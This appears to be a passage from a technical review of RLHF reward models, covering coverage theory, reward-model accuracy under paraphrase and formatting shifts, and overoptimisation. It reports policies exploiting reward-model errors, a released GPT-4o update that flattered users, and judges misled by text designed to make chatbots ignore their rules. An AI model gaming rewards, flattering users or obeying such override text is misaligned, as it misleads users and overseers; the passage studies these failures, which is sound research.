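Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons, as long as the data covers the features of the best response. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons. They also prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

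The result also depends on the reference used. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so a lowest plausible score has to be measured relative to some reference. The calculation above used C. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data, which here belong to B. Relative to B, A is reliably better by 0.1, while any advantage of C or D depends on one label. With k = 2, the method picks A regardless of that label. Pessimism protects against relying on uncertain gains, but it can also keep a policy close to familiar responses when all of them are bad.

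Nobody can calculate the penalty exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in RLHF as a rough substitute because it also keeps the policy close to familiar responses.

Their analysis also suggests that the next pair to label should be the one whose difference in features the existing comparisons cover worst. In the example, that means comparing an answer in the wrong language with one in the right language.

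### Coverage as a ratio

When the starting model wrote the labelled responses, Song and colleagues' coverage ratio is a policy's probability of writing a response divided by the starting model's probability of writing it. Global coverage requires this ratio to be at most a single number, C, for every policy, while local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model.

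For example, suppose the starting model gives three responses probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. A policy that always writes the third response makes it 100 times as likely as the starting model does, so the global limit is 100. A policy with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 can raise the third response's probability only to about 8%, so the local limit is about 8.

These limits determine how much a small error can grow. If ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the starting model's responses, then DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the global limit. The same formula holds for RLHF if C is the local limit, which is never larger than the global one. In the example, the bound for RLHF is about one-twelfth of the bound for DPO.

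The proof that DPO needs global coverage can be simplified to an example. In the example, a model gives two equally good responses a probability of about 50% each, and gives a third response, which may be terrible, a probability near zero. Raters see only the first two. A policy that gives those two 30% each and the third 40% has the same DPO loss as the starting model, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two rated responses changed relative to each other, and both fell by the same factor.

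In RLHF, the third response would appear in 40% of the policy's samples during training. If the starting model gave it a one in a million chance, the KL penalty would subtract about 12.9β from the reward for each of those samples, where β is the penalty's strength. The proof also requires a limit on the reward model's scores, because a high enough score for the third response would outweigh the penalty.

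The local limit can still be very large. A policy can raise a response's probability from one in a million to 10% at a KL divergence of only about 1.1, and from one in ten billion to 10% at a divergence of 2. Song and colleagues therefore doubt that the KL penalty is strong enough to act as real pessimism. Explicit pessimism has better guarantees, but they think it requires too much computation for language models.

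Real divergences are much larger. Two small models trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts reached KL divergences of 45 for the smaller and 69 for the larger. At 45, a typical summary is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as likely as it was under the starting model. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the average factor per token is at least 2.3. A guarantee that multiplies errors by such a large number is useless as a forecast, but it can still explain why one method drifts more than another.

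Song and colleagues tested that explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is calculated on the policy's own samples, so it needs no new labels. For the larger model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

The ratio also does not account for similarity between responses. In the four-response example, D never appears in the data, so its ratio is infinite, but the features it shares with the other responses still give it the right score. High ratios therefore show where the labels provide no direct evidence, and the features determine how well those responses can still be scored.

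### When the prompts change too

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, extend this analysis to prompts. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and prove that the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most

(prompt factor) × (policy factor) × √L

where L is its average squared error on the data it learned from. The prompt factor measures how far the prompts in use differ from the labelled ones, and the policy factor measures how far the policy has moved from the models that wrote the labelled responses. Both equal 1 when nothing has changed.

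Each kind of prompt contributes its squared share of use divided by its share of the labels, and the prompt factor is the square root of the total. The table shows how the limit on the error depends on the share of medical questions in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, if medical questions make up 10% of use, √L is 0.1 and the policy has not moved.

| Medical comparisons | Prompt factor | Limit on average error |
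|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | infinite | none |

A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, because rewards range only from 0 to 1. The policy factor is 5 if the policy gives half its probability to a kind of response that made up 1% of the labelled responses. With 1,000 medical comparisons, this raises the limit from 0.13 to about 0.68.

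Based on these figures, a developer should probably first label the kinds of prompt and response that are common in use but rare in the data. Replacing 990 ordinary comparisons with medical ones would lower the limit from 1.00 to 0.13. This would cost about $168,000 at the $170 estimated earlier for a specialist comparison. Lowering the limit as far without changing the mix would take a dataset about 55 times as large, if the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. At $15 per comparison, that would cost more than $80 million.

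The comparison is only a rough guide, because the formula gives an upper limit and the true error may be much smaller. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting both more preference data and data closer to the policy's own responses, but they do not derive a rule for dividing a budget between the two. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, so a developer may want to collect more labels for rare but dangerous requests than their share of use would justify.

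They do derive a rule for how many responses per prompt a policy should write when a reward model scores them, which requires no human labels. If every response costs the same, one response to each of as many prompts as possible is best. If processing a new prompt costs eight times as much as writing a response, four responses per prompt is best.

### Where the assumptions come from

The theorems take the features as given, but a language model learns most of them in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. Zhu and colleagues describe the features as the output of a pretrained model with its last layer removed, and a reward model learns to compute scores from them. If pretraining has taught a model to represent a polite refusal similarly in English and French, labels on the English refusal will affect the score of the French one.

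*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pretrained model a reward model is built on affects which values it favours. In the study, reward models scored every item in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". A reward model that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, but built on Meta's Llama, favoured "Freedom".

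Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With a different dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved some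 of the original model's abilities.

One-word answers to such questions are probably rare in preference data, so they are a reasonable test of what a reward model does where labels provide little guidance, though a poor test of how it ranks long answers to practical requests. The choice of original model was far from the only influence on how reward models ranked words, explaining only about a quarter of the variation.

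Pretraining can also help, as it probably did when InstructGPT followed instructions in French. But the comparisons don't guarantee that the features a model learns in pretraining will link the right cases. For example, a model might link a correct medical answer to a wrong one because both are written in the same confident style.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

The theorems are most reliable about what data cannot show. Their positive guarantees depend on conditions that language model training rarely meets.

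Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, and that the score is a weighted sum of them. Developers often adjust the whole network during reward training, so the features change too. When the score is not a weighted sum, the error limit that Zhu and colleagues prove includes a term that does not disappear however many comparisons people provide. They leave open whether a better proof could remove it.

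Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, show that even when the reward is a weighted sum of features, training can recover the exact weights only if the data varies in every direction the features allow. They consider this unrealistic, because features from a limited range of prompts vary in far fewer directions. They instead assume that the part of any response's features outside the covered directions shrinks as the dataset grows, and prove that the policy's shortfall then falls in proportion to 1/√n. But this assumes that a large enough dataset will cover every kind of case, which is doubtful if developers keep collecting similar prompts. Li and colleagues also assume the true rewards are known, so their result does not cover mistakes in a learned reward model.

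Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each response has one true score and that raters' judgments differ from it by random amounts, which follow the same distribution for every pair. These assumptions fail when most raters share a bias or when raters' values differ.

A developer also can't calculate most of these limits. The formula from Tang and colleagues requires L, the squared difference between learned and true rewards, which they acknowledge usually can't be observed from comparisons. The prompt factor requires knowing the mix of requests that users will send in future. A developer can, however, directly measure how often a reward model agrees with people on new comparisons, including ones chosen to be unlike its training data.

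## How much accuracy do reward models lose on unfamiliar inputs?

Reward models lost an average of 2 to 21 percentage points of accuracy when researchers translated, reworded or reformatted the text being scored. Models trained to recognise correct maths solutions did no better than guessing on chat and code. Much of this loss seems to occur because reward models rely partly on surface cues, such as wording and layout, that were associated with quality in their training data.

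### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Random scoring would get half the pairs right, so a fall from 94% to 78% is more serious than it looks, because the model's advantage over chance shrinks from 44 points to 28. Other tests require the reward model to score one good response above three worse ones, which random scoring would do 25% of the time.

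The highest possible accuracy also varies between tests. Raters often disagree, so no reward model can match every label when the labels record raters' preferences, but 100% is possible when one response is correct and the other is wrong. Comparing a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs is therefore safer than comparing raw scores from different tests.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula gives the favoured response an 80% chance of winning in each of 100 pairs. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of those responses are better. Researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. When the average gap is large, the model's confidence is of little help in spotting its mistakes.

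Researchers can also make an edit that should not affect the ranking, such as adding a space before each comma, and check whether the reward model still gives the same response the highest score. This test needs no new human labels, but it covers only the edits that researchers think to try.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small public reward model trained on English summaries. They translated the prompts (the original texts), the responses (the summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time.

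| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses cost more than three times as much accuracy as unfamiliar prompts, and they also made the model overconfident.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them control the size of the shift. Light damage to the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Heavy damage lowered both, and calibration became better than on undamaged text. Slightly unusual responses may therefore be the most dangerous, because the model's confidence overstates its accuracy on them. Translation had a similar effect to light damage.

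Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, possibly because the model scored summaries largely on how they were written and made little use of the source text.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two scores alone, by flagging pairs in which both were low. When both the prompt and the responses were translated, this method ranked a translated pair as more unfamiliar than an ordinary one 77% of the time, against 50% by chance. The method is therefore weak, and it relies on the absolute size of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine.

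The translation software of the time may also have blurred the differences between good and bad summaries. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger translator, GPT-4.1, and tested reward models built on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on chat responses fell from 75.2% to an average of 66.5% when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. Both studies used European languages with plenty of training text, so the loss could be larger in languages with little training text.

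### Edits that should change nothing

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, the standard set of test comparisons, and tested ten of the highest-ranked public reward models as of December 2024. Most edits changed both responses in the same way, so the better one should still have scored higher. The table shows some results for one leading model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

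| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Add spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Delete one word from each text | 91% | 89% |
| Mistype a letter in 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the layout of right and wrong maths answers | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "bad" to correct code and "good" to wrong code | 93% | 22% |

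The comments in the last edit are deliberately misleading, but they do not affect what the program does. An accuracy of 22% is far worse than guessing, so the comments usually influenced the reward model more than the code did.

Some of the edits are unlikely in ordinary use, and the language model that wrote the paraphrases may sometimes have changed the meaning. The paraphrasing result is still the most worrying for everyday use, because users and policies constantly express the same content in new words. Of the seven models that output a score, the one that was most accurate on the original text was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 edits.

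### Why layout can stand in for quality

The maths result shows how layout can affect a reward model's scores. In RewardBench's maths pairs, every correct response puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong response puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts without changing the reasoning, accuracy fell by 22 points, so the layout must have decided the result in at least 22% of pairs. The correct responses' scores fell and the wrong responses' scores rose.

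A reward model can learn to rely on a cue such as a boxed answer because its loss falls whenever it scores the chosen response higher, whatever the reason. Suppose the boxed answer wins in 90% of the training pairs where only one answer has a box. A model that relies only on the box will be right on 90% of those pairs, and on 90% of similar test pairs from the same source. If both answers have a box, it can only guess. If the wrong answer is the boxed one in 90% of pairs, its accuracy drops to 10%.

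On an ordinary test, this model would score the same as one that checks the maths and is right 90% of the time. Spotting a box is also much easier to learn than checking a proof. Real reward models probably combine both kinds of evidence, which would explain why accuracy fell to 73% rather than close to zero. The combination varies between models. Another model in the study, InternLM2-20B-Reward, scored 94% before the swap and 95% after it.

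More comparisons from the same source would strengthen the cue as much as the real evidence. Comparisons that break the link between the cue and the preferred answer, such as pairs in which both answers have boxes, would weaken the cue. During training, a policy can also learn to produce the cue instead of a better answer.

#### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording without collecting more human labels. They had a language model paraphrase every response in HelpSteer2, an earlier version of NVIDIA's dataset, in which people scored responses individually. They then trained a model to minimise

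(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human score, y′ is the paraphrase of response y, and α is 10. The first term penalises differences from the human score, and the second penalises different scores for the two versions. If people gave a response 4 and the model gives it 3.5 and its paraphrase 3, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 2.5.

The table compares this "regularised" model with a standard one that the researchers trained on the same human data.

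| Type of test | Standard: original → edited | Regularised: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On reasoning, the standard model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Regularisation cut the drop on chat from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from higher accuracy on edited chat and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the original chat. On safety, the regularised model was less accurate on both original and edited inputs, possibly because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

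The benefit extended beyond paraphrases to the other kinds of edit, none of which the model had seen in training. Across these, the loss of accuracy on chat shrank from 15.9 points to 8.3. Using the same paraphrases as ordinary extra training examples helped less, giving 80.8% accuracy on edited chat.

The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. A language model judging the results preferred the regularised model's choices in up to 59% of cases. This is a useful gain from a method that needs only some machine-written paraphrases, but accuracy on edited reasoning was still almost 16 points below accuracy on the originals.

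### Unseen prompts and harder tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. The drop combines the effects of unfamiliar prompts, harder tasks and a different format, in which most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones.

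The four-way format can account for only part of the drop in scores, so the rest must come from the material. A model fails a four-way choice only if the correct response loses to at least one of the other three. A model that is wrong on 5% of pairs should therefore fail at most 15% of four-way choices, if the wrong responses are equally easy to reject. The format alone could lower a score from 95% to 85%, but most leading models scored between 72% and 80%.

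Unfamiliar prompts do not seem to explain most of the loss in accuracy. One strong model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 91.7% at recognising responses that stayed on topic but only 37.5% at recognising responses that obeyed a precise instruction, such as "Answer without the letter u". Both tests use unseen prompts and the same four-way format. Checking for a forbidden letter is a different skill from recognising a relevant answer, and a reward model could lack that skill on familiar prompts too.

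There is some evidence that developers had tuned their models to the older test. Malik and colleagues trained many reward models themselves, and these models' scores on the two versions matched more closely than other developers' models' scores did.

Across 113 reward models, scores on the new test had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of results when each model picked the best of 16 responses. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Even with a high-scoring reward model, a policy improved much less if the two came from different starting models or had been trained on different kinds of prompt.

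#### When the right answer depends on the user

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can follow different preferences. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail, and then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, for example, a terse, formal definition suits someone who wants precise legal wording, while a long, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

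Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so always favoring one style doesn't help a reward model. A model that always scores the formal definition above the casual explanation would choose correctly for the lawyer but not for the workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on four-way choices.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored highest of the 24 model configurations on pairs, at 70.0%. It scored 49.2% on four-way choices from the same material, so the change of format alone lowered its score by 21 points. On RewardBench 2, which uses mostly the same four-way format, it averaged 78.4%. The model was therefore much worse at matching a response to a particular user than at identifying a response that was better for everyone.

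Zhou and Li also phrased each prompt in three ways. The same model ranked all four responses in the same order across the three phrasings for only 58% of the prompts. Language models wrote all the material, in English, and people checked a 20% sample. Real users may express their preferences less clearly, or in ways that these tests do not cover.

### Scoring each step of a solution

Process reward models score each step of a solution, so they can identify where the reasoning went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early version was tested on 224 questions from science and maths exams published after its training data was collected. Picking the best of 100 solutions by their step scores still worked better than scoring only finished solutions or taking the most common answer. However, the solutions came from the same kind of model as those in the training data.

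Unlike earlier models, reasoning models write long solutions in which they try ideas, express doubt and start again. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a leading process reward model, could guide these models. At each step, the reasoning model wrote five possible continuations and the reward model picked one.

This raised the accuracy of all four standard maths models on all three tests, in one case from 36% to 48%. For three reasoning models, it lowered accuracy in eight of nine cases, by about 1 to 5 points. In the ninth, it raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on olympiad problems from 24% to 41.5%, so the reward model's scores can sometimes help reasoning models.

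Dontsov and colleagues then searched the reward model for internal features that were more active on reasoning models' text than on ordinary solutions. They found 50, of which 40 responded to formatting such as blank space, punctuation and special characters. The other 10 responded to mathematical content or the structure of a mathematical argument.

This fits the surface-cue explanation but does not prove it. The researchers selected features that distinguish two differently formatted kinds of text, so they would probably have found many formatting features even if the explanation were wrong. They did not test whether removing those features changed the scores. Some of the reasoning models also had little to gain. In one test, Qwen3-8B solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt and only 75% with four attempts.

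*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, a smaller case study of 23 problems, used another Qwen model and its process reward model. It also found poor results on unfamiliar problems, and step scores were less reliable at later steps in the reasoning.

A reward model can score reworded solutions consistently and still miss faulty reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* reports that rewording a correct solution barely changed the scores of leading process reward models, but the models often failed to detect errors that the researchers had introduced into the reasoning. A thorough test therefore needs both edits that should change the score and edits that shouldn't.

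### Does the design of the reward model matter?

Most of the reward models described so far are explicit, meaning they compute a score with an added output layer. DPO produces an implicit reward model, which gives a response a high reward if training made that response more likely.

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The table shows each kind's average accuracy.

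| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models were generally less accurate than explicit ones when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The difference was much larger in a simpler experiment, where the researchers trained both kinds to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, using only four ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing. Both kinds were perfect on those responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time.

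An implicit reward model learns by changing the probabilities of particular words. Suppose a policy begins its answer with "Yes" 30% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 20%. Training on pairs where "Yes" beats "No" might raise "Yes" to 60% and lower "No" to 5%, which leaves 35% for the other two words. If their relative probabilities stay the same, "Sure" falls to 21% and "Nope" to 14%.

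Each is now 0.7 times as likely as before, so both have the same reward, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that this happens for one-word responses if the model's internal representations stay fixed. The implicit model then scores exactly 50% on words it has not seen in training. With longer responses, training can even give an agreeing paraphrase a lower reward than a disagreeing one, which would explain the 2%.

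An explicit reward model scores the language model's internal representation of the whole response, so training it to score "Yes" higher also raises the score of "Sure" if the two have similar representations.

Another explanation was that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but never wrote one, so it did not need to be able to write correct routes to recognise them.

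Implicit models did better than explicit models under one kind of shift. Those trained on chat scored 10 points higher on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. One of the tests was RewardBench's maths set, where the layout reveals the correct answer, so part of the advantage may come from that cue. The same problem affects the explicit models' 98.8% in the table.

Zhou and Li compared two versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward model scored 62.7% on pairs, and the version trained with DPO scored 55.4%.

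#### Language models as judges

Generative reward models are language models that act as judges, as in AI feedback. They had no general advantage on new inputs in the tests, even though they can reason about each input.

Razin and colleagues found that a simple generative reward model, which scores a response by its own probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the response is good, behaved much like their explicit models. The three generative judges in *reWordBench* lost about as much accuracy as the other models. The accuracy of one judge with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 8% on safety pairs when a prompt included text designed to make chatbots ignore their rules. The same text lowered the accuracy of another judge of that size only from 92% to 89%, so the judges' training probably mattered more than their design.

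Judges did better at some tasks and worse at others. On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on maths, compared with 77.6% for the model with the highest overall score. But it scored 80.5% at recognising on-topic responses, compared with the other model's 98.4%. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each judge and reported the better score, which slightly favours the judges.

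In *RMGAP*, a Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters ranked four responses at once and picked the right one 49.3% of the time, about as often as the best explicit reward model, which was about 30 times smaller. But the judge gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller model.

A judge's written explanation is not always a good reason to trust its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested judges on comparisons from HelpSteer3 and found that they often chose the right response but gave a flawed critique. The rate was 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This mismatch was very rare in maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer, but a judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by luck. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger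 models may make fewer such mistakes.

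## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against a reward model?

As a policy trains against a reward model, its responses usually improve at first. If training goes on too long, they get worse even though the reward model's scores keep rising, a problem called overoptimisation. Several remedies delay or reduce the decline, and a few have stopped it in small experiments. These remedies mostly fail when all the available reward models make the same mistakes.

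### How training finds the mistakes

Training moves the policy away from the responses that people compared and towards anything that scores well, including bad responses that the reward model overrates. Tang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the reward model scores the new responses less reliably and further training amplifies its errors.

Optimisation can greatly amplify a reward model's errors. The optimal RLHF policy weights each response by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Overrating a response by 1 point therefore multiplies its odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1, 55 when β = 0.25, and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

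Suppose the starting model makes a certain kind of bad response once in 100,000 attempts, so raters have probably never seen one. If the reward model overrates it by 1 point and scores everything else equally, a policy trained with β = 0.1 will produce it 18% of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a learned one grows exponentially with the size of the reward model's errors and with 1/β.

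### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

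The researchers optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. It generates n responses to a prompt and selects the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

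These curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation. The table shows the best-of-n curve for a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score |
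|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so choosing the best of 16 responses gives 90% of the possible gain. Reaching d = 4 this way would take an impractical 24 million responses to one prompt, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point without generating that many.

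The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the best-of-n curve does. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 responses, later correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

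One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 responses, the proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Given 30,000, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model is therefore also imperfect, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

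#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in the proxy's scores would not make quality fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and the variance of true quality is three times that of the error. Selecting responses that score 1 point higher then raises true quality by 0.75 points on average, so more selection still helps.

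Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the decline, though they did not test this separately.

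### Do more labels or larger models prevent it?

More labels and larger reward models both help. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a larger proxy reward model had a smaller b and about the same a, so quality peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. A larger policy gained less from training, probably because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

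Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models barely beat guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. Reusing old labels is therefore no substitute for collecting new ones, at least with so few comparisons. They found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

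Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, they prove that the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most

σ√(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit, and only more labels can.

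The logarithm makes additional labels much less valuable. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 1 million raises the limit on the gain by 21% if p is 1, and by 37% if p is 0.01. At $15 per comparison, the cost rises from $150,000 to $15 million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could produce. A curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no random errors, and 95% to 96% when simulated disagreement changed about a third of the labels. A straight line in M explained only about half.

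The evidence for the square root is less clear. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so their results measure the value of labelling new prompts. Extra comparisons on the same prompts might be worth less. They used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses rather than training policies.

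#### Is it only an effect of simulated judges?

The problem also appears without a simulated gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test by Bai and colleagues, who split real human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They optimised a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. Both scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

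DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also describes DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for response length changed the curve, but quality still declined, so length does not fully explain the decline.

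### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Three days later the company began to withdraw it.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had looked good in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

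We can only infer that this was overoptimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured, because OpenAI has not published how reward scores and response quality changed during training. The learned signal may have overrated flattering responses that most users would have disliked. Or it may have correctly predicted that users would click thumbs-up, but those clicks were a poor measure of what was good for them.

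More ratings would help in the first case, but in the second they would teach the model to flatter more accurately. OpenAI's remark about agreeable answers and the good results of the user trial fit the second explanation better. Gao and colleagues' experiments cannot represent that problem, because they define the gold model's judgements as correct.

### Keeping the policy close

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect as stopping early. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score whether or not they had trained with a penalty. The penalty reduced the damage by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, which also limits the possible gain. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

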